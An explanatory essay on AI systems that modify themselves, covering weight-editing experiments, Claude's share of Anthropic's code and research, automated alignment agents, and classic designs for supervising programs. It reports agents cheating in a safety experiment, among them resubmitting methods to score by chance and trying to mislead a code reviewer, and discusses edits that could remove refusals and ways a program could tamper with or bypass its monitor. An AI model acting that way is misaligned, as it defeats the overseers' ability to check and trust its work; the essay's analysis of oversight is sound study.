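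In one session of the first version, answers were limited to 4,096 tokens. The diagnosis showed that 80.5% of answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of those that finished were right. The model compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and weakened the difference in a late layer, which made the results worse. After several more failures, it tried layer 8, an early layer. It averaged the hidden states of 20 finished answers and of 20 unfinished ones, took the direction between the two averages, and removed 5% of that direction from two matrices. This edit improved results in three paired tests. In the last test, 14 answers became right and 4 became wrong. The model then submitted the edit.

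Fan and colleagues then tested the edit on 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, or about 43 more correct answers out of 3,920. The increase was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.038).

### Answers that never end

The second version of the experiment gave better results. In its first eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit in five and submitted it in three. On the same 490 problems, the edit from session 2 scored 61.3% and the edit from session 8 scored 63.8%. The best edit scored 6.6 points higher than the original model, or about 260 more right answers.

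This edit was even simpler than the one to layer 8. It added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer. These layers keep a running summary of the text so far, and the bias helps determine how quickly they forget it. Raising the bias should make them forget faster, which may be why the model got stuck less often.

Most of the 6.6-point gain probably comes from answers that now finish before reaching the token limit. Unfinished answers count as wrong, and the model's instructions were to make an edit that clearly reduced them without lowering accuracy. Fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit. On one problem, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the limit, while the edited model finished and got the answer right.

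Raising the token limit has a much larger effect than any of the edits. The original model scored 22.4% on practice problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and 57.2% on new problems from the same collection with a limit of 16,384. But a higher limit uses more computing time on every answer and doesn't help a model that is stuck in a loop. An edit that stops loops is therefore useful, though it mostly lets the model use abilities it already had.

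### Damaged copies and smaller models

Fan and colleagues also ran a test with a known fault. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model with strong random noise, after which the copy solved no problems. The undamaged model then had to repair the copy, knowing only that some values were corrupt. It found a weight 1,397 times as large as the typical weight in its matrix. The largest weight in any other output matrix was at most about 162 times the typical weight in that matrix. The model capped the extreme weights in the matrix with the largest outlier and in 19 others.

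The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 new maths problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. On six sets of image problems that the model had not used in the repair, the copy regained 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy. The debugging was impressive, although the fault was conspicuous. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy scored 55.0% in maths, so the 19 unnecessary changes lowered its score by 22 percentage points.

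Smaller models from the same family did much worse at editing their own weights. The 2-billion-weight model never tested itself, and nearly all its code failed. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise, kept adding edits after its tests showed that the edits broke it, and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to 0.0%. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the test could not detect a loss of accuracy.

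The paper concludes that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale. The evidence is thin because it comes from one family of models and very few sessions. When models of all sizes had the same limit of 16,384 tokens, even the largest withdrew its edit. The sessions do suggest that larger models are better at testing an edit and acting on the result, and the researchers think scale contributes more to this than to making the edit.

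### Whether the gains accumulate

Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before, so the 63.8% comes from a single edit. Fan and colleagues write that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, but even if the three submitted edits were unrelated, their accuracies would be in ascending order one time in six.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) presents SELFWRITE, a system in which edits accumulate over generations. In each generation, Qwen3.8-27B reads its own answers to 500 fresh maths problems. Eight parallel sessions of the model then each write a program that makes one edit to the weights. The system tests every edit on 500 hidden problems, called the "gate", and merges the best one if the edited model scores higher than the current model. The edited model then writes the next generation's edits.

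The first four generations gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points on the gate, and the fifth gained nothing. The third gain amounts to 2 more right answers out of 2,000. On a separate test set, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75% over the whole run, or 29 more right answers out of 2,000. That gain is small enough that chance may account for some of it. The gains did not grow with each generation, although one might expect them to if each version were a better editor than the last.

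Ling and colleagues tested this more directly by having Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model that Astra had repaired, edit itself. The model chose one or two of 318 blocks of weights, saw some of their values and statistics, and proposed a simple operation, such as multiplying some of the weights by a number. A separate program kept the edit if the model then solved enough additional practice problems. In the best runs, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. One edit to just 16 numbers brought MATH-500 accuracy to 24.2%.

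These were the best of many runs. Runs the researchers had picked in advance from the stronger version of the experiment gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500. The model also showed little understanding of what it was doing. In its most successful single proposal, it multiplied one block of weights by −1.979 and claimed this would undo a mistaken multiplication by the same number. Undoing that would have required dividing. Its whole explanation for another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", a sentence from a maths answer it had just seen.

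Random edits sometimes worked as well as self-edits. In a like-for-like comparison on GSM8K, the best model from random search scored 32.8% and the best self-edited model scored 31.9%. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement with the same budget, while self-editing reached 17.3%. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a score may come from search rather than understanding. Astra's best edit is harder to attribute to search because it used a direction computed from the small model's hidden states, which the random search could not have produced.

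Ling and colleagues also tried a version in which the editor kept its original weights and only the model solving the problems changed. It did about as well on average, so letting the edited model write the next edit brought no clear benefit, at least in this small model, although recursive self-improvement depends on that step.

| System | What writes the change | What decides whether to keep it | Do changes accumulate? | Best reported result |
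|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | A training program, using the model's notes | Score on later questions | No | 33% → 47% on passages |
| Takehi and colleagues | A larger model | The larger model | Not tested | 7.9% → 48.1% on MATH-500 |
| Fan and colleagues | The model itself | The model, after a test on reserved problems | No | 57.2% → 63.8% on new maths problems |
| SELFWRITE | The model itself | Score on hidden problems | Yes | 76.30% → 77.75% on new maths problems |
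| Self-WSP | The model itself | Score on practice problems | Yes | 7.0% → 32.2% on MATH-500 |

### Testing the model again after an edit

A safety test run before an edit measures an earlier version of the model. The results may not hold after even a small edit, since changing 16 numbers more than tripled one model's score on MATH-500. Zhang and Li limit how much each edit can alter a matrix, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't show what the edited model will do.

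These experiments measure accuracy, mostly in maths, but not safety, even though the same kind of edit can remove a safeguard. In earlier work that Fan and colleagues cite, researchers weakened a direction in this way to stop models from refusing harmful requests. If an edit meant to stop loops also weakened refusals, it would still pass a maths test. None of these teams reports such a case, though the self-trained models in *Your Agent May Misevolve* did become less safe.

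Who runs the test matters too. The 9-billion-weight model ruined itself because it chose problems that could not reveal the damage. SELFWRITE avoids this by hiding the gate problems from the model and not letting it influence whether the system accepts an edit. A safety test would need the same protection. In the repair experiment, the researchers did not block access to files, so the model could in principle have looked for the undamaged weights, though their logs show that it did not.

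One advantage of direct edits over ordinary training is that each edit is a short program that people can read, compare with earlier versions and undo. But someone who reads that an edit adds 0.5 to a bias in every linear-attention layer still can't tell how the model will respond to a dangerous request. The model's own explanation may not help either, as its explanation about the price of a chair shows.

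Another language model could inspect the new weights. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to pick out models that someone had deliberately corrupted, using only the weights and running no code. It succeeded in 10 of 10 runs for a small model corrupted during training, 7 of 10 for one corrupted afterwards, and 23 of 32 cases involving malicious add-on weights. It never found the trigger for the bad behaviour or described the behaviour. A monitor like this might alert people to a problem, but they would still have to run the model to find out what it was.

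The safer course is to repeat the safety evaluation after every edit. Fan and colleagues call for this at the end of their paper, and want every new version "confirmed by a person before it is used". They also hope that deployed models will keep improving where they fail, and that robots will rewrite themselves between tasks. Human review is hard to combine with such frequent editing. A person can review the three edits from eight research sessions, but a thousand robots that each edited themselves daily would produce a thousand new versions a day. A simple program could compare each set of weights with an approved list and block any that aren't on it, but somebody would still have to evaluate each version before adding it to the list.

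## AI systems that write and review the code of AI laboratories

Language models write much of the code that AI laboratories use to train, test and run the next models, so people there already struggle to review machine-written changes as fast as they arrive. In this case the self-modifying system is the laboratory as a whole, and each new model can work on the programs that produced it.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures about this.

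### How much of the code Claude writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It probably understates Claude's part, because the attribution has gaps and some of the other lines came from ordinary programs that generate code. Suppose engineers merge 1,000 lines, of which Claude wrote 820, an ordinary program generated 100 and people typed 80. Claude's share is 82% of all the lines, but 91% of the lines written by Claude or a person. Anthropic's leaders have estimated Claude's share at 90% or more, but their estimate also covers scripts and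 experimental code.

Claims that AI writes most of a laboratory's code were more doubtful in 2025 than a year later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that the prediction had not come true even at Anthropic.

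The typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines measure quantity, not quality. A model that writes 300 lines where a person would have written 100 triples the count without getting any more done.

Anthropic gives every new model a test that is closer to AI improving AI. The model receives a program that trains a small neural network and must make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, so real training runs are unlikely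 to speed up by anywhere near 52 times.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams on how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected more strongly to an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the level of detail of the questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

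### Research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure that covers research as well as code. It rates work on a scale from Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, choose a response, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

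Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the share in March as 1%, so nearly all the rise came within about five months. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none of the measured work was at level 5.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal records such as messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-made work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A threshold can also make a change look larger than it was. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude, or in people's willingness to let it work alone, could have raised them all to level 4. The scale is also new, and Epoch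 AI describes its list of more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5, as a first attempt.

Other companies have published less. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist links a change in the pace of progress to AI's growing contribution to its own development.

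These statements are hard to compare, because one gives an amount of code and another describes a level of skill. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic industry-wide reporting on how much of the work AI does. Companies also do not report how much of the improvement in their models comes from ideas that AI produced.

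### From a proposed change to production

A change written by a model typically reaches production in four steps:

1. An engineer describes the task, and an agent writes the code.
2. Automated tests run the changed program on cases where somebody knows the right answer.
3. A second model, or a second copy of the same one, reads the change and looks for mistakes.
4. A person approves the change, and it becomes part of the shared code.

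At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they are merged and looks for bugs, security flaws and other defects.

Anthropic worked out that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. The checks used at the time had missed all of these bugs, so this is a real improvement, but Anthropic does not give the reviewer's false alarm rate.

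Anthropic attributes the faulty code to its engineers, so the exercise mostly measured how well Claude finds human mistakes. Claude now writes most of the code, so its ability to find its own mistakes matters more.

Suppose a set of changes contains 90 bugs that the tests don't reveal. An automated reviewer catches a third of them and a human reviewer catches half. If the bugs one reviewer misses are unrelated to the bugs the other misses, 30 remain. If the human also catches every bug the automated reviewer does, 45 remain, and the automated reviewer has added nothing. A model that reviews its own code could be equally redundant, because whatever made it write a bug may also make it overlook the bug.

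### Whether models are lenient towards their own work

A model may also prefer its own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this on summaries of news articles in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). Models tended to score their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing, those that improved also favoured that writing more.

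Using another company's model as the judge may not remove the bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as models become more capable. Neither study was about reviewing a laboratory's code. The bias could be smaller there, because it is often easier to establish that code has a bug than to establish how good a summary is.

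Anthropic checked for such a bias in one of its own measurements. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models only the session up to that point, and had each propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025.

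In another 127 moments, where the person's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore did not simply prefer Claude, though it could still have had a milder bias, and Anthropic reports no verdicts from human judges on the same choices. The 64% also does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of one and 20% of the other would win 42% overall.

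A Claude judge decides whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. In May 2026, it rated 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks as successes, up 50 percentage points in six months. If the judge is lenient, the 76% is too high, but leniency that stayed constant over those six months could not explain the rise.

### Automated researchers that correct other models

Claude also works on making models safer. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work took up about 12% of the computing power Anthropic used for research carried out by AI, compared with about 6% for all its AI research. In a trial Anthropic published in April, Claude agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. However,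 people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment closer to a laboratory's routine work. The experiment covered ten alignment failures in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. An alignment failure is a way in which a model behaves against its developers' intentions, such as by deceiving or flattering users. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read what the others had tried, wrote a short paper describing a new training method, and wrote the code for it. If the code passed review, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result.

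The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculates how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

It then takes the geometric mean, so that a method can't succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting another. Suppose a method raises the score on one benchmark from 0.60 to 0.80, closing 0.5 of the gap, and on a second from 0.50 to 0.60, closing 0.2. The geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.32. If the second score had stayed at 0.50, the geometric mean would have been zero, although the ordinary average would have been 0.25. The scoring program also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's ability in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

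For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the researchers' open-ended test conversations.

The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea for each failure after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a fairer test, they started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well.

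Another copy of Opus 4.8 reviewed the code before each training run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. A further check compared the code with the agent's paper and rejected the code if the two differed materially. Approval applied only to the exact code reviewed, and the scoring program refused anything unapproved. This is stricter than ordinary code review, though the same model wrote and reviewed the code.

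After each run, a monitor searched the agents' full records for cheating, and Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases it flagged. These checks found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In 10, it had imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some attempts fell into more than one group). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, a resubmission that scored higher by chance. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because Claude was checking its own models' work and may not have recognised every case. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

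In the experiment most relevant to self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some initial safety training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally gives. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and it tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached a safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison probably overstates how well Sonnet 5 did, because Sonnet 5 was aiming for that score, which covers ten failures, while Anthropic's training has to cover much more. The experiment still shows one Claude model doing a useful part of another's training.

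All this depended on people knowing what to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that in research without a benchmark, even agents that are not sabotaging anything may make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The laboratory would then wrongly believe that its next model was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of research, which includes judging whether benchmarks are adequate.

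### How far people still direct the process

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the latest outside estimate of how much such systems speed up a laboratory. It drew on extensive access to the company. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment's main conclusion is that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for more than half of the acceleration, according to the same conclusion.

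That is less than the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff poll, but both could be right. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic also applies to its own organisation, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the overall gain is:

speedup = 1 ÷ ( (1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s* )

If two thirds of the work goes 4 times as fast, the work as a whole goes 1 ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2 times as fast. Even if that two thirds took no time, the whole would go only 3 times as fast. The remaining third might be waiting for training runs, choosing what to try next and reviewing code.

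Whether this counts as self-modification depends partly on the definition. Each Claude model helps produce the next, which is recursive self-improvement in a weak sense. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point. Sarma and colleagues found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

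Sceptics regard choosing what to work on as the most important part of the work, and people still make most of those choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from users in general. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Anthropic itself reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

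Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude does well. An engineer who only chooses directions can then steer much more work than before. METR also argued, in its criticism of the February risk report, that research could accelerate substantially and become riskier before anyone fully automates it. thezvi goes further and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That is a strong conclusion to draw from an estimate with such a wide range, and he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit bottlenecks.

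People still seem to set the direction, as the sceptics say, but they can choose a goal without understanding the changes a model makes to reach it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Human approval also means little if reviewers don't have time to read what they approve. If an engineer who used to spend 40 minutes reviewing one change now receives eight in that time, each gets 5 minutes. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and the obvious way to relieve it is to rely more on the automated reviewer, until people approve changes without checking them.

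*When AI builds itself* does not report how often people reject a change that the automated reviewer has passed. That rate would be the most direct evidence of whether human approval still matters. Human review is already rare in the monitoring of agents at work. Anthropic's system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 to people.

A careless approval can also have lasting effects. Sarma and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised a laboratory's research agents could subtly influence the development of future AI systems. An honest mistake in training code could do the same, and the affected model might later review that code.

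Outsiders could check whether human review still works. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators may be able to publish only part of what they find. METR was free to publish the highest-level conclusions of its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to thezvi, the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge how long people are likely to remain necessary.

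## Reference monitors and B-brains, early designs for supervising programs

When people can't review everything a program does, they can have another program do some of the checking, but then they need a reason to trust the checker. The US Air Force faced this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. Many of them would write their own programs, and one of them might be a spy.

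James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) reported the conclusions of an expert panel, which did not think that break-in attempts could show that a system was secure. Every known attempt on existing systems had succeeded, but even a failed attempt would have shown only that one team had not found a flaw. The panel recommended building security around a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The monitor had to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to verify.

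### Checking every file access

In a typical operating system, an ordinary program can't operate the disk itself. It has to make a system call, a request that hands control to the operating system. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes the check at this point in terms of subjects such as users, objects such as files, and operations such as reading. The permissions form a table called an access matrix:

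| User | Payroll file | Notes file | Backup program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Read | Read, write | None |
| Ben | None | Read | Run |

If a program Ann is running tries to write to the payroll file, the operating system finds only "read" in her row and blocks the write, regardless of which program made the request or why.

Suppose the monitor is not tamperproof, and Ann's program can write to the memory that holds the table. The program adds "write" to her row, repeats its request and gets permission. The monitor still checks the request correctly, but against a table the program has altered. EURISKO's records of worth had the same weakness.

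If the system doesn't always invoke the monitor, users can get around it. For example, a backup program may be allowed to read the disk without a check because it has to copy everybody's files. Ben can run it to copy the payroll file into his own folder, then read the copy. Anderson concludes that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamperproof and small enough to verify. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* applies the check to the operating system too.

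A monitor that nobody can tamper with or avoid may still contain a mistake. For example, it might check a file name in the program's memory before the operating system reads the name again to open the file. A program that changes the name between the two readings can get approval to open a file of notes and then open the payroll file instead. People can find such an error in a few hundred lines of code, and may be able to prove that no others remain. If programmers leave one error in every 1,000 instructions, a monitor of 2,000 instructions has about 2 errors and an operating system of 250,000 has about 250. According to the second volume, a monitor is "small enough" if somebody can prove it correct.

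Anderson used these requirements to explain what was wrong with GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but it suspended this check for most of the operating system, even when the operating system was working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Several teams had also broken into it, so it was not tamperproof. Anderson thought every other commercial system of the time deserved similar criticism.

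A reference monitor allows any action its table permits, sensible or not. If the table lets Ann delete her own files, a faulty program running on her behalf can delete all of them. The design also depends on users being who they claim to be, the hardware working, and the table having been filled in correctly.

### A brain that watches another brain

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, described a different kind of supervisor in section 6.4 of *The Society of Mind* (1986). He imagined a mind with two parts. The A-brain senses the outside world and acts on it, while the B-brain can observe and influence only what happens inside the A-brain.

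If A is repeating itself, B might make it do something else. If A seems confused, B might suppress A's activity. B might also make A take a broader view when it is occupied with too much detail, or make it remember something that B rates as good. For most of this, B needn't understand A's task. Minsky compares B to a counselor or management consultant, who can assess how clients go about their work without knowing all the details of their profession.

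A program that ended any answer at the tenth repetition of a sentence would have stopped the model that wrote one sentence 549 times, and it would have needed no knowledge of mathematics to do so. A reference monitor would not have stopped the model, because repeating a sentence breaks no access rule.

But repetition can be part of a correct calculation. In Minsky's example, A adds a long column of numbers one at a time, and B, which detects only the repetition, may interrupt it. B could also wrongly flag Turing's kind of adding program. A B-brain therefore raises some false alarms even when it works as intended. A correct reference monitor raises none under its own rule, though the rule may prohibit harmless actions.

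The B-brain is also harder to check. People can compare a reference monitor's decisions with its table, but no table defines "confused". B can also change how A learns, so B's mistakes could still affect A after the task ends. Minsky suggests that a C-brain could watch B, and so on, but doesn't say who would check the last one. He also warns that the system might become unstable if A and B watched each other too closely.

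In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Singh (2003) found that few people had tried to implement much of Minsky's theory, partly because he presents it in fragments. Minsky's book contains no design for a B-brain that could be built or tested directly, so the idea is best read as a suggestion about what a supervisor could usefully notice.

### What no checker can decide

Both kinds of supervisor act while a program is running. It would be better to know beforehand that the program will never do harm, but a theorem by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice limits how far this is possible. Rice (1953) proved it for classes of sets of numbers in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, where he states that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive".

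Some properties of a program depend on what it does rather than how it is written. Rice's theorem implies that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing had shown in the 1930s that no program can solve this in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that used it to check whether the second program would stop, and then did the opposite. The first program's answer would then be wrong whether it was "stops" or "runs forever".

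Now suppose that a checker *D* could always determine whether a program will ever delete a file. For any program *P* and input *x*, we can write a new program *Q*:

1. Run *P* on *x* in a simulation that can't touch any real files.
2. Delete a file.

*Q* reaches line 2 only if *P* stops, so *Q* deletes a file exactly when *P* stops on *x*. Applying *D* to *Q* would therefore tell us whether *P* stops on *x*, which would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so *D* can't exist.

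The same argument works for other properties. If a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property, line 2 only has to make *Q* behave like some program that has it. If the do-nothing program has the property, we can apply the argument to the opposite property instead.

The theorem rules out a checker that answers correctly for every program. It doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a delete instruction, or to whether a program will delete a file within its first 1,000 steps, which a checker can settle by running it for that long. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of states, so in principle a checker could go through them all, but a single kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

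A checker can be completely reliable if it rejects every doubtful program. The simplest such checker would reject any program that contains a delete instruction or anything that could create one. It would never approve a program that deletes a file, but it would also reject *Q* when *P* runs forever and *Q* is harmless. Proof-carrying code rejects fewer harmless programs. The programmer supplies a proof that the program is safe, and a checker verifies the proof before the program runs. Like the Gödel machine, this method rejects every program for which nobody has found a proof.

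Rice's theorem means that no acceptance test can correctly sort every possible new version of a self-modifying system into safe and unsafe. Löb's theorem concerns a different limit, on what a system can prove about a successor that reasons as it does. The system can still restrict itself to versions that its test can classify correctly. A monitor that watches a single run avoids the problem because it doesn't have to predict whether *Q* will delete a file. It can block the deletion when *Q* tries to make it.

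### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider examined monitors that see each step a program is about to take and can stop the program before that step. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. In the following list, OK(*r*) means that run *r* of the program complies with the rule.

- Whether a run complies depends on that run alone, and not on what the program might have done in other runs.
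- Later steps can't repair a violation. If OK(*r*) is false for a partial run *r*, it is also false for every longer run that begins with *r*.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. If OK(*r*) is false, there is a number *i* such that OK is already false for the first *i* steps of *r*.

The second condition is necessary because a program may end at any moment. If a monitor allowed a violation that later steps were supposed to repair, those steps might never run. Computer scientists call rules that meet all three conditions safety properties. Each requires that some definite bad thing never happen.

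"No network message after a secret file is read" is a rule of this kind, adapted from one of Schneider's examples. A machine with two states can enforce it:

| Current state | Program reads a secret file | Program sends a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret read | Allow, and change to "secret read" | Allow | Allow |
| Secret read | Allow | Stop the program | Allow |

Suppose a program sends a message, reads a secret file, does a calculation and then tries to send another message. The monitor allows the first three steps and stops the program before the fourth. It needs only one bit of memory, however long the program runs.

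Deciding what counts as sending a message is harder. Looking up a website's address, for instance, sends a query to another computer. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and that the rule works only if its definition of sending covers them all. The program must also be unable to change the monitor's one bit back to "no secret read".

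This rule is stricter than its purpose requires, because it stops messages that have nothing to do with the secret. But a monitor of this kind can't enforce a narrower rule that prohibits only messages that reveal something about the secret. Suppose the secret is either 0 or 1, and the program reads it and sends "1". The message reveals the secret if the program would have sent "0" for the other value, but reveals nothing if it would have sent "1" either way. The monitor sees the same run in both cases, so the narrower rule fails the first condition, and the monitor has to enforce a stricter one.

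A monitor also can't enforce a rule that something good must eventually happen, such as "a customer who has paid eventually gets the service", because the service might still come however long the customer has waited. Once the seller has taken the money, the monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

A ten-second deadline is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment. A monitor still can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. If the deadline is a number of program steps, the monitor can prevent a violation by stopping the program. Monitors can therefore enforce only safety properties, but not all of them.

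A monitor that can delay actions can do more than one that can only allow or stop them. For example, it could hold a payment until the seller has delivered the service, and cancel the payment if the service never comes. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a monitor that holds an AI agent's actions in a staging area and decides later, when it may have more information, whether to let them take effect. The monitor must tell the agent about any action it refuses, so that the agent doesn't carry on as if the action had happened. Holding works for a file change or an email, but is less useful if the agent needs a reply from outside before it can continue.

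### When the program can rewrite its own code

Self-modification mainly threatens checks that rely on reading the code before it runs, like the one Turing planned for the ACE. An automatic analysis usually starts with a map of which instructions can follow which. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* notes that no such map is available for a program that changes its own code as it runs.

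Schneider and a colleague built prototypes that insert a monitor's tests into a program's own code, which is faster than running a separate monitor. But a self-modifying program may overwrite those tests. A reference monitor outside the program is much less vulnerable, as long as the program can't write to it. A request to open a payroll file has to pass the same check whether a person wrote the code making the request or the program wrote it while running.

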